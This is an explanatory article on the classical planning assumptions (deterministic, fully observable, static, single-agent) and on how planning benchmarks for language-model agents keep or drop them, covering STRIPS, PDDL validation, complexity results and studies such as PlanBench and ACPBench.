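# Deterministic, fully observable, single-agent assumptions in planning tests of language-model agents

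## What does a classical planning test ask of a language model?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can choose and order actions in advance to reach a goal. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, date the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted a wheeled robot to act on its own. STRIPS (1971), one of the first planning programs, chose actions for Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Planners still describe actions much as STRIPS did.

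Classical planning is the most restricted form of planning. Actions always work as described, the planner knows the whole situation, nothing changes unless the planner acts, and no one else is present. Researchers now give classical planning tasks to large language models to find out whether the models can plan. A score on such a test is evidence about tasks that meet these conditions.

### States, actions and a goal

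Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard definition. A planning task has five parts:

- a set of states S, where a state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, as far as the task is concerned;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function γ, which takes a state s and an action a and returns the next state, γ(s, a);
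- an initial state s₀;
- a set of goal states G.

The transition function is undefined for many pairs of state and action, which means that the action is not applicable in that state. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold for it to be applicable, and its effects are the changes it makes. A plan is a fixed list of actions. It is valid if the first action is applicable in s₀, each later action is applicable in the state produced by the previous one, and the final state is in G.

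Three rooms, A, B and C, are in a row, so a robot can get from A to C only through B. The robot starts in B, and a parcel in A must end up on the floor of B. The robot can move to a neighbouring room, pick up the parcel if it is in the same room, and put the parcel down in the room where the robot is. The robot has three possible positions and the parcel has four (on the floor of A, B or C, or held by the robot), which makes 3 × 4 = 12 states. The goal doesn't specify the robot's position, so all three states with the parcel on the floor of B are goal states.

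The robot has ten actions: four moves between neighbouring rooms, three pick-ups (one per room) and three put-downs. Twelve states and ten actions make 120 state-action pairs, but only 22 of them have a next state. In the other 98, the robot would be leaving a room it is not in, picking up a parcel that is somewhere else, or putting down something it does not hold.

The shortest plan has four steps:

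| Step | Action | Robot | Parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | B | A |
| 1 | move from B to A | A | A |
| 2 | pick up in A | A | held |
| 3 | move from A to B | B | held |
| 4 | put down in B | B | B |

No shorter plan works, because the robot has to enter A, pick up the parcel, return and put it down. A six-step plan in which the robot first visits C and comes back is also valid. If the passage between A and B were blocked, there would be no plan, and the correct answer would be that the task is unsolvable, as the online course text *What Is Planning?* points out. Some tests deliberately include unsolvable tasks.

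The whole problem forms a graph with 12 nodes, one for each state, and an arrow for each applicable action. A plan is a path along the arrows. Planning is trivial with 12 states, but the graph grows very quickly. Nau (2004), in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, calculates that a small harbour with five locations, three robots, three piles and 100 containers has about 10²⁷⁷ states.

### PDDL and the validator

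Nobody can write out a graph of that size, so planning researchers use a compact notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from the late 1990s. A PDDL task comes in two files. The domain file sets out the types of object, the facts that can hold and the actions. The task file names the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. Here is the pick-up action from a domain file for the parcel example:

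```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?r - room)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (parcel-at ?r))
  :effect (and (parcel-held) (not (parcel-at ?r))))
```

The symbol `?r` stands for any room, so one entry covers picking up the parcel in A, B or C. The precondition requires the robot and the parcel to be in that room. The effect makes it true that the robot holds the parcel and false that the parcel is on the floor of that room.

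A state in this notation is a list of the facts that are true. Whatever the list leaves out is false, a convention that Russell and Norvig (2010), in *Classical Planning*, call the closed-world assumption. The parcel task starts with `(robot-at B)` and `(parcel-at A)`, along with a few permanent facts about which rooms connect. To get the next state, one removes the facts that the action makes false, DEL(a), and adds the facts that it makes true, ADD(a):

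γ(s, a) = (s − DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a)

After the robot's first move, the changeable part of the state is {`robot-at A`, `parcel-at A`}. Picking up the parcel removes `parcel-at A` and adds `parcel-held`. The fact `robot-at A` carries over because it is not among the action's effects.

Seven true-or-false facts can change in this domain, which allows 2⁷ = 128 combinations, far more than the 12 states counted above. The extra combinations describe impossible situations, such as the robot being in two rooms at once or the parcel being nowhere. They do no harm, because a plan never reaches a nonsensical state if the initial state and the actions are properly written (Nau, 2025, *Deterministic Representation and Acting*).

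A validator is a program that executes a proposed plan on the formal task and reports whether every step is applicable and whether the plan reaches the goal. The usual one is VAL, the validation tool of the International Planning Competition. Suppose a model proposes this:

1. move from B to A
2. pick up in A
3. put down in B

The validator executes steps 1 and 2 and stops at step 3. Putting the parcel down in B requires `robot-at B`, but the robot is still in A. A person skimming the list could easily miss the error, since each action exists and the order looks sensible. The plan "move to A, pick up, move to B" also fails. Every step is applicable, but the robot ends up in B still holding the parcel, so `parcel-at B` is still false.

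Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues include a real report of this kind. In one of their tasks, two servers share some traffic, and the goal is to shift all of it to the first server and switch off the second. When an agent tries to switch off the second server immediately, the validator returns the number of the failing step and the condition it violates: the server's load must be 0, but it is 1.

A validator can only check a plan against the formal task. If the PDDL files omit a condition that matters in a real warehouse, the validator will accept plans that would fail there. A valid plan can also be longer than necessary. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, count any valid plan as a success, which planning researchers call satisficing planning. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues do the same but also score length, dividing the length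 of the shortest plan by that of the submitted plan. The six-step detour through C would count as a success in both studies, and its length score in the second would be 4/6, or about 0.67.

### What the task takes for granted

The standard list of classical assumptions comes from a 2004 textbook, *Automated Planning: Theory and Practice*, by Malik Ghallab, Dana Nau and Paolo Traverso. They begin with a general system in which events can happen by themselves, an action can have several possible outcomes, and an observation function determines how much of the state the agent sees. They then add eight restrictions to get the classical system. In Nau's notation, full observability means that the observation function returns the state itself, and a static world has an empty set of events.

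Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, has its own vocabulary for classifying tasks by the agent's environment. Researchers who write tests for language models often borrow it. For example, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues classify all their tasks as fully observable, deterministic, static, discrete, known and single-agent. The table lists the two vocabularies side by side.

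| Ghallab, Nau and Traverso | Meaning | Russell and Norvig | The parcel task if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | There is a limited number of states | Discrete (roughly) | The parcel can lie at any point along a corridor, so its position has endlessly many values. |
| Fully observable | The agent can know the whole state at every moment | Fully observable | The robot sees only the room it is in and has to search for the parcel. |
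| Deterministic | Each action has exactly one outcome in each state where it can be used | Deterministic | One pick-up in five leaves the parcel on the floor. |
| Static | Nothing changes except through the agent's own actions | Static | The door between A and B swings shut from time to time. |
| Explicit goal states | Success means reaching one of a given set of states | No direct counterpart | The robot must also save its battery, so some deliveries are better than others. |
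| Sequential plan | The solution is a list of actions in a fixed order | No direct counterpart | The solution contains a branch: if the parcel is not in A, go to C. |
| No durations | Actions take effect instantly | No direct counterpart | Each move takes a minute, and the parcel must reach B before a van leaves. |
| Offline planning | The planner gets no news from the execution | Offline problem solving | Halfway through the delivery the planner learns of a blocked door and revises the remaining steps. |
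| Not listed separately | The agent has the rules in advance | Known | Nobody has told the agent that it must be in the same room as the parcel to pick it up, and it finds out by trying. |
| Not listed separately | Nobody else acts | Single-agent | A second robot keeps taking the parcel to C. |

The 2004 list could omit the last two rows because other parts of the set-up already cover them. The planner receives a description of the whole system as its input, so it knows the rules. If no events occur, a second agent has nothing to do. Nau's slides from that year treat other agents as one way for a world to stop being static. His 2025 slides explicitly include "just one actor" in the list.

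Two of the terms are easy to misread. In Russell and Norvig's vocabulary, "sequential" is the opposite of "episodic" and means that earlier choices affect later ones. This is true of every planning task, whether or not its solution is a simple list. "Known" is also different from "observable". A robot can know every rule of the parcel task without knowing where the parcel is, or see all three rooms without knowing what its gripper can lift.

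The assumptions also depend on one another. According to *Automated Planning*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, full observability is strictly necessary only for the initial state when actions are deterministic, because the planner can then predict all the later states. For example, a robot that knows where a parcel is at the start never has to look again if its actions are deterministic. If its gripper can slip, it does have to look again, so full observability matters at every step. Outside events also make a world seem non-deterministic to the planner, according to the same slides, even if each event follows a strict rule. Dropping one assumption from a test may therefore make another more important or harder to keep. Eight assumptions that can each hold or fail allow 256 combinations. Nau's 2004 slides cover a handful of them and leave out the "247 other combinations".

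### How the task reaches the model

The most direct method is to paste the PDDL files into the prompt. Corrêa and colleagues give each model the domain file and the task file, two worked examples from other domains (each with a sample task and a valid plan), and a short checklist of common mistakes. The model has no tools and has to write the complete plan as text between two tags. VAL then checks that text.

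The alternative is to describe the task in ordinary language and keep the PDDL hidden. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues do this with two documents, one for the rules and one for the particular situation. In the server domain, the PDDL requires that a server's load plus one be no greater than its capacity. The prose version is "The server must have available space", followed by an explanation of what that means. The model answers with one action per line or with the word UNSOLVABLE, and a program converts the answer into PDDL actions for the validator. For the parcel task, the prose might read, "The robot can pick up the parcel only when both are in the same room."

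Prose is closer to how people put requests to a language model, but translating a task into prose can introduce errors. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, write the descriptions from the PDDL files and then checked them by hand, but they concede that a translation error may have survived. A model could follow a mistranslated description faithfully and still fail validation. The answer also has to be readable by a program. A plan that sends the robot to a nonexistent room D counts as malformed, so the validator never checks whether the steps make sense.

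In both versions, full observability means that the prompt contains the entire initial state and the model receives no further information about the state after that. It has to work out where the robot is after step 3, or step 300, using only the rules and its own previous text.

### Offline and online

Both of these methods are offline, meaning the model produces the full plan before any action takes place. The test remains offline even if the model thinks at length, writes several drafts or criticises its own work, because none of that brings in new information from the environment. In an online test, the model calls a tool to carry out one action, observes the response, and then chooses its next call. The solution can then be a policy, a rule for choosing the next action based on what the agent has observed so far, rather than a fixed list of actions.

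Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues run the same tasks in both ways. Their online agents have nine tools. Seven are for inspection actions, which return information, such as the goal, the rules, the current state or the actions taken so far, without changing the state. The agent uses the eighth to execute an action and the ninth to end the attempt, claiming either that it has reached the goal or that the task is unsolvable. A call that names an unknown object only produces an error message, but an inapplicable action, such as picking up the parcel from the next room, ends the attempt as a failure. The researchers chose this rule because such an action could be dangerous in a real system, and they note that a more lenient rule would favour online agents.

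Each attempt is also limited to 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is greater, and the agent does not know this limit. The parcel task would get 20 calls. An agent could use four calls to read the task, inspect the state before each of its four actions, and then submit, making 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 13 calls.

Letting the agent act online in this way doesn't change the environment. Each action still has one outcome and nothing changes unless the agent acts, so an inspection action returns only what a careful agent could have worked out from the initial state. Inspection is useful only for catching the agent's own errors in tracking the state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use this to prove a small proposition, that an online agent with enough calls can always do at least as well as an offline planner built on the same model. The agent can read the task, work out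 a complete plan privately, and execute it step by step, which takes nine calls in the parcel example. If a model scores lower online than offline, as theirs did, the cause must lie in how the agent goes about the task, not in the environment.

### Random worlds and random models

"Deterministic" describes the environment. A language model's answers can still differ from one run to the next, even if the prompt is identical. Executing the four-step plan always puts the parcel in B, but a model asked for a plan a hundred times may write that plan ninety times and omit the pick-up the other ten.

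A model's answers vary because it usually picks each next piece of text at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely candidate. Corrêa and colleagues set it to 0.1 for every model except GPT-5, which accepts only 1.0. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues almost always use 0, but warn that commercial models' answers can still vary at that setting.

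Both groups give a model one attempt at each task in a given set-up, so a solved task shows that the model found a valid plan once, not that it reliably does. Luck partly evens out over many tasks. If each of the 360 tasks used by Corrêa and colleagues were a coin toss for the model, its total would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 9.5 tasks, or 2.6 percentage points. For the 40 solvable tasks used by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the standard deviation would be about 3.2 tasks, or 8 points. These are upper limits, since most models solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The error margins that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues report cover the choice of tasks but, as they state, not variation between runs.

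In a classical test, any difference between two runs comes from the model or the software that serves it, because validating the same plan again always gives the same verdict. If a robot's gripper slips one time in five, however, a sound plan can fail and a flawed one can succeed, and a single run can't separate the effect of randomness in the model's output from that of randomness in the environment.

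## Why does classical planning assume so much away?

Researchers introduced the classical assumptions while working with a real robot, Shakey, and several of the assumptions were false for it. Shakey was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors. It rolled through a few rooms and pushed large boxes, and was named for the way its camera shook when it moved. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) presented its planner.

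Cordell Green's earlier planner for the same robot worked by proving theorems, and Green had to write separate axioms for everything that an action leaves unchanged. When the robot drives across a room, a box in the corner stays where it is, but the program might have to prove this again after every move. Researchers call this the frame problem. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note that preceded the paper, avoided it by listing only the facts that each action adds or deletes and assuming that everything else stays the same. Planners still use these add and delete lists. They let a planner compute the next state with little computation, but the result is correct only if each action changes exactly what is on its lists.

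Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, name three further simplifications: a static world, instantaneous actions and only one action at a time.

### The execution monitor

When Shakey carried out a plan, the result often differed from the state STRIPS had predicted, because the robot's information or movements were inaccurate. The team kept the planner simple and wrote a second program, PLANEX1, to deal with failures. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains how PLANEX1 worked backwards from the goal to compute a "kernel" for each point in the plan, the set of facts that must hold for the remaining steps to succeed. The kernel before a step contains the step's preconditions, plus any facts in the next kernel that the step does not itself bring about.

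These are the kernels for the four-step parcel plan, leaving out the permanent facts about which rooms connect:

| Kernel | Facts that must hold | Steps still to do |
|---|---|---|
| After step 4 | `parcel-at B` | none |
| Before step 4 | `robot-at B`, `parcel-held` | put down |
| Before step 3 | `robot-at A`, `parcel-held` | move to B, put down |
| Before step 2 | `robot-at A`, `parcel-at A` | pick up, move to B, put down |
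| Before step 1 | `robot-at B`, `parcel-at A` | all four |

After every action, PLANEX1 checked the kernels from the end of the plan to the beginning and resumed the plan at the first one that was true. Suppose the gripper slips in step 2. The robot is in A and the parcel is still on the floor, so the kernel before step 2 is true and the robot tries the pick-up again. If somebody has meanwhile carried the parcel to B, the final kernel is true and the robot stops. If the parcel has ended up in C, no kernel is true, and PLANEX1 calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

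Fikes describes a longer scenario in which the robot has to push three boxes together and its information is wrong in three ways. Box B1 is already next to B2, a box it doesn't know about, B5, is in the way, and a door it expects to be open is closed. The robot bumps into B5, backs away, photographs it and tries again. When it finds out where B1 is, it skips pushing B1 to B2. At the closed door it makes a new plan that goes through two other doors, then returns to the original plan for the last push.

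The monitor also simplified the problem by taking the robot's sensor readings as given. Fikes and Nilsson note that it did not account for sensor errors or have the robot look again when a reading left a fact undecided.

### A shared language and a competition

STRIPS was the basis for most planning research for many years, but research groups could not easily compare their programs. In 1998 Drew McDermott and a committee created PDDL and a first set of common problems for the first International Planning Competition. According to the manual, *PDDL* (Howe, Knoblock and colleagues, 1998), the purpose was to encourage researchers to evaluate planners on standard problems in comparable notations.

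Five planners took part that year. By 2004 there were 19 in the deterministic part alone, according to *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (Hoffmann and Edelkamp, 2011). The organisers had first called this part "classical" but renamed it because "deterministic" was less ambiguous. Later competitions dropped more of the assumptions, mostly in separate tracks. *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues) lists these tracks by year.

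| Year | New in the competition | Assumption dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | PDDL and the first common problems | None |
| 2002 | Numeric variables and actions with durations | Finite, no durations |
| 2004 | A probabilistic competition | Deterministic |
| 2004 | Facts that become true at set times, whatever the planner does | Static |
| 2006 | Plans that must work without any observations | Fully observable |
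| 2011 | Partly observable tasks with probabilities | Fully observable, deterministic |
| 2016 | Tasks that may have no solution | None |

Researchers have been testing planners without the classical assumptions for more than twenty years. The International Planning Competition's probabilistic competition ran seven times between 2004 and 2023, under several names (*Probabilistic and Reinforcement Learning Track*). For 2026 the organisers announced a first track for epistemic planning, which deals with what agents know and believe (*Call for Domains*). Classical planning is therefore one track among many, and testing language models only on classical tasks is a choice.

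### What the assumptions buy

The most obvious benefit of these assumptions is that a plan can be a plain list of actions, which a validator can check in a single pass. If each of 20 steps had two possible outcomes, one list could produce up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of outcomes, and a guarantee that the plan works would have to cover all of them.

When actions never fail, "shortest plan" also has one clear meaning, and in the parcel task that plan has four steps. If one pick-up in five fails, the robot needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the average delivery takes 4.25 steps. The robot succeeds within four steps with probability 0.8 and within five with probability 0.96, but no number of steps guarantees success. A test designer would have to decide which of these figures to score.

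The same goes for proofs that a task is unsolvable. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so a task with 12 states never needs more than 11 steps. A planner that has explored every reachable state without finding the goal has proved that no plan exists. With the slipping gripper, the task is solvable if the robot only has to succeed with probability 1, because it can keep trying, but unsolvable if delivery must be guaranteed within a fixed number of steps.

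Finally, a search method that works on one classical task can be run on any other. For the 2004 competition, Hoffmann, Edelkamp and their collaborators modelled airport ground traffic, oil pipelines, power networks and mobile phones in the same language. Earlier competitions had a separate track for planners that their programmers adapted to each domain by hand. Researchers criticised this track because nobody knew how to account for the human effort, and in 2004 no such planner entered.

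Some domains had to be simplified to fit classical planning. The power-network task was a deterministic variant of an existing benchmark. In the 2000 competition, the plain STRIPS version of an elevator domain omitted the more interesting constraints.

### How hard planning becomes without them

Complexity theory measures how much harder planning becomes without a given assumption. The problem is usually to decide whether a plan exists, and its difficulty is measured by how the worst-case time or memory needed grows with the length of the task description. A task with *n* true-or-false facts has up to 2ⁿ states, so even a short description can define an enormous graph.

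Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, shows that classical planning is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (as *n*², say, rather than 2ⁿ), however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

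A modest amount of memory is enough even when the shortest plan is exponentially long, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where 20 discs take 1,048,575 moves. Bylander's method never writes the plan down. To check whether state T is reachable from state S in at most N steps, it tries every possible state as a midpoint and runs the same check on each half, with N/2 steps. This saves memory but repeats an enormous amount of work. With 20 facts there are about a million states, but 20 halvings reduce any plan to single steps, and the program stores only a few states for each halving.

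Bylander also shows that the problem stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. The pick-up action in the parcel example is already that complicated. The exact complexity is still unknown for actions with one precondition and one effect, the case that Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues study in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (2026). Bylander's result applies to every kind of planner, including language models.

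These are worst cases, however, and many test domains are much easier. In the blocks world, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. Hoffmann and Edelkamp cite proofs by Malte Helmert that in most competition domains, finding some plan takes polynomial time, while finding a shortest one is NP-complete and so probably takes exponential time. A test that accepts any valid plan can therefore be far easier than one that requires a shortest plan, even on the same tasks.

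When outcomes are unpredictable but the state is fully observable, planning is EXPTIME-complete, so running time grows exponentially in the worst case. Littman (1997) proved this in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* for plans that must reach the goal with at least a given probability. The solution is a policy, which must specify a suitable action for every outcome. Exponential time is enough because a program can write out all 2ⁿ states and then solve the resulting graph in time polynomial in its size.

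An agent that is uncertain about the state and observes nothing has nothing to react to, so its plan is again a fixed list of actions. Haslum and Jonsson (1999) proved in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* that finding such a plan is nevertheless EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory needed grows exponentially. The planner must track the set of states that are still possible, called the belief state. Five true-or-false facts give 32 states but 2³² sets of states, about 4.3 billion, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of these sets.

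*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) showed that planning is 2-EXPTIME-complete when the agent sees only some of the facts and must reach the goal with certainty. This means that the worst-case time grows as an exponential of an exponential. The planner has to handle sets of possible states and plan different actions for different observations.

| Task | Solution | Class | What grows exponentially | Proof |
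|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | List | PSPACE | Neither memory nor, as far as anyone has proved, time | Bylander |
| Unpredictable outcomes, full observability | Policy | EXPTIME | Time | Littman |
| Uncertain state, no observations | List | EXPSPACE | Memory | Haslum and Jonsson |
| Uncertain state, partial observability | Policy | 2-EXPTIME | Time, doubly | Rintanen |

Probabilities can make planning even harder. Rintanen cites a proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that, without observations, no program can always decide whether some plan succeeds with at least a given probability below 1. A longer plan might always do slightly better, so the search has no safe stopping point.

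Tests for language models usually have short plans and a limit on steps. If plans may have only polynomially many steps, the classical problem is NP-complete, as Haslum and Jonsson note, and Littman's problem, which keeps full observability but drops determinism, is PSPACE-complete. Dropping determinism still appears to make the task harder, but the gap is smaller than in the table.

### A second scale for Markov decision processes

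Much of the work on uncertain outcomes uses a different model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP assigns a probability to each outcome of each action and a reward to each step, and the agent aims to maximise the expected total reward. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observations instead of the state. A Dec-POMDP has several cooperating agents, each with its own observations.

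Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that MDPs are complete for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and that POMDPs with a finite horizon, meaning a fixed number of steps, are PSPACE-complete. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-complete, assuming the horizon is smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in exponential time.

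POMDPs are harder than classical planning, even though both are PSPACE-complete, and random outcomes don't make planning easier, even though MDPs are in P. The MDP and POMDP results assume an input that lists every state, whereas a PDDL file lists only the facts. The harbour from Nau's slides has a short PDDL description but so many states that an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states would never finish.

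An MDP is harder to solve, in complexity terms, when researchers describe it compactly, by its facts, than when they list all its states. Littman showed that a compact description moves the fully observable case from P to EXPTIME. Haslum and Jonsson report that compactly described POMDPs with a limited number of steps are EXPSPACE-complete. Classical planning becomes easier if all its states are listed, because it is then a search for a path through a graph, which a computer can do very quickly.

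Letting the agent choose its actions one at a time doesn't remove the difficulty. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that an agent in a POMDP most likely cannot efficiently compute its best next action during execution, even after unlimited preparation.

### Can one translate the hard cases into the simple one?

Planning researchers can defend the classical assumptions as a way to isolate the combinatorial core of planning, the problem of choosing and ordering actions that interfere with one another. Bylander's result supports this defense by showing that planning is already very hard when the agent knows everything and nothing goes wrong. Fikes and Nilsson suggest that such severe simplifications may have been necessary for early progress, and add that most researchers believed techniques developed on the simple case would carry over to more realistic ones. One way to apply them to such cases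 is translation, in which a program rewrites a task with uncertainty as a classical one and gives it to an ordinary planner.

This works well for some kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the robot can pick up the parcel in A only if the lamp there is on, but it doesn't know whether the lamp is on and can't check. It can flip a switch to "on", which leaves the lamp on whatever its earlier state. The translation replaces the fact `lamp-on` with two facts, `known-on` and `known-off`, both false at the start. Flipping the switch makes `known-on` true, and picking up the parcel in A now requires `known-on`. A classical planner will find a five-step plan that works whether or not the lamp was on at the start: move to A, flip the switch, pick up the parcel, move to B, and put the parcel down.

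With *n* unknown facts, this translation needs only 2*n* new ones. It loses nothing as long as every action has the same effects wherever it is applicable, because a fact then stays as uncertain as it was until an action sets it. Haslum and Jonsson prove more generally that planning without observations remains PSPACE-complete, like classical planning, if the starting state is uncertain but the actions are deterministic and their effects don't depend on the state.

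If the switch is replaced with a button that toggles the lamp on or off, pressing it no longer makes anything known. In a task with many such actions, the planner may have to keep track of which combinations of facts are still possible. The task can still be translated into a classical one by creating a new fact for each possible state, meaning "this state has not been ruled out". Every action then has a definite effect on these new facts. But 10 unknown facts require 1,024 new ones, 20 require about a million, and 30 about a billion.

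Individual tasks may have shortcuts, but no general method can avoid the growth. Rintanen proves that planning without observations is EXPSPACE-hard even if every action is deterministic, and EXPSPACE is provably larger than PSPACE. A translation into classical planning that always ran in polynomial time would contradict these results. For tasks with unpredictable outcomes and full observability, nobody knows whether an efficient translation exists, because nobody has proved that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE. Planners often use a rougher method that treats each action as having a single outcome and plans again when a different outcome occurs.

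The opposing view is that classical planning leaves out what makes acting hard. In *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, written while Shakey was still in use, Munson (1971) argued that a robot must monitor its own plans if its software cannot fully model its surroundings. The exponential translation only partly supports this view, because it shows that some uncertain tasks are much larger combinatorial problems, not that they are a different kind of problem.

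Shakey's box B5 is a better argument for it. In Fikes's scenario, the robot learns about B5 by driving into it. The robot's model contained no such box, so planning with that model could not have revealed it. Both lamp translations, by contrast, start from a list of what the robot doesn't know, and B5 was not on any list.

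## Which benchmarks keep the assumptions, and what have they shown?

Benchmarks that take their tasks from PDDL keep all the classical assumptions, while several newer agent benchmarks drop one or more. The table below compares ten benchmarks, the first four of which use PDDL tasks. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo et al., 2022) tests models on producing plans in two standard domains, and *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz et al., 2025) turns PDDL tasks into short questions. The other two PDDL benchmarks are the competition tasks of Corrêa et al. and the suite of Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) tests plans for using software tools.

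| Benchmark | Certain outcomes | Full state given | Static world | One action at a time | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for one announced change in the replanning test | Yes | Yes |
| ACPBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competition tasks of Corrêa and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suite of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | Yes | Yes (online agents have to ask for it) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
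| Agent Planning Benchmark | Not modelled, but one setting has a broken tool | No, some cases leave out information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | Yes | No, the agent has to look for objects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TravelPlanner (trip planning) | Yes | No, except in a version that supplies the travel data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen Lake (crossing slippery ice) | No | Yes, if the prompt shows the map | Yes | Yes | Yes |
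| tau2-bench (customer service) | Tools yes, simulated user no | No | No, the user can change things | Yes, in turns | No |
| Gaia2 (everyday phone apps) | Mostly | No | No | No, events occur while the agent works | Not in every task |

The last column counts decision-makers. Some of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks involve 29 planetary rovers or 49 vehicles, and in one ACPBench domain eight people trade items. These count as single-agent tasks because one planner decides what all of them do and only one of them acts at a time.

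ALFWorld's household tasks have been used both with and without the assumption of full observability. Kokel and colleagues use these tasks but describe the whole situation in the question. *EvoPlan* (2026) calls the fully described version "closed-world". In the open-world version, which *EvoPlan* also uses, the agent has to explore to find the objects.

Researchers do not always define these assumptions the same way. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sorts environments by eight pairs of attributes, including deterministic or not, fully or partially observable, and single-agent or multi-agent. None of the pairs separates a static world from one that changes by itself. The paper classes live websites as non-deterministic because updates and pop-ups make the next page hard to predict. In the table above, a live website would fail the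 "static world" column.

### Blocksworld and renamed symbols

In 2022, most claims that language models could plan rested on common-sense tasks, which a model might solve by recalling a familiar procedure. Valmeekam and colleagues wanted explicit rules and automatic checking, so they used Blocksworld, a standard domain in which one hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. The model receives these rules in English, along with one solved example and a new task, and a validator checks its plan.

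In a later version of the paper, InstructGPT-3 solved 41 of 600 Blocksworld tasks (6.8%) and GPT-4 solved 206 (34.3%). According to Corrêa and colleagues, the tasks were small, with at most five blocks, and none needed a plan longer than 16 steps. In one task, the orange block had to go on top of the red one, but a yellow block was in the way. GPT-4 moved the yellow block to the table, needlessly moved the red block there too, and then stacked orange on red. Its plan counted as a success even though it took six steps instead of four.

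GPT-4's difficulties went beyond search. In another test, the model received a state and a list of applicable actions and only had to give the resulting state. It was right in 191 of 600 cases (31.8%). A model that makes such mistakes about the state of the blocks will also propose actions that are not applicable.

In one PlanBench test, the block in the hand is moved on top of another block partway through a plan, and the model has to write a new plan. The prompt announces the change, so the model doesn't have to notice it, which is the hard part of dealing with a changing world. The task is therefore an ordinary classical one with a different initial state. GPT-4 solved 289 of 600 such tasks, more than in the main test, perhaps because part of the work was already done.

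Valmeekam and colleagues also released versions in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of objects, facts and actions. In the parcel task, for example, `pick-up` might become `x7q`. The new names make no difference to a classical planner, which works from the actions' preconditions and effects, but a language model may rely on the fact that people usually hold things after picking them up.

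Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured how much names matter by renaming symbols in the same 40 Blocksworld tasks. The older model Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 tasks (67.5%) with the normal names and 16 (40%) with all action and fact names replaced. The shortest plans stayed the same length, so only the vocabulary can explain a real difference. With 40 tasks, the size of the effect is uncertain, and success did not fall at every step, since it was already 37.5% with three quarters of the names replaced. Deliberately chosen names can do more damage than random ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a model to invent deceptive names and report that these can cut planning success by over 70%, even for reasoning models.

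### The component skills

Kokel and colleagues test seven skills separately because a failed plan doesn't show which skill the model lacked. They use yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about 13 domains. The examples below apply their question types to the parcel task, in which the robot starts in B and the parcel in A.

| Skill | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Can the robot pick up the parcel now? | No |
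| Progression | Where is the robot after it moves to A? | In A |
| Reachability | Can the parcel ever be in the gripper and on the floor of B at the same time? | No |
| Action reachability | Can the robot eventually put the parcel down in C? | Yes |
| Validation | Is "move to A, pick up, move to B" a plan for this goal? | No, the parcel is still in the gripper |
| Justification | Can one leave the detour through C out of the six-step plan? | Yes |
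| Landmarks | Does the robot have to hold the parcel at some point in every plan? | Yes |

Answering "no" to a reachability question requires a proof, and the classical assumptions make one possible. One method is to assume that actions never make any fact false. If a fact is unreachable even under this assumption, it is unreachable in the real task. This reasoning works only if the listed actions are the only source of change. If a second robot might also act, analyzing the first robot's actions alone cannot prove that a fact is unreachable.

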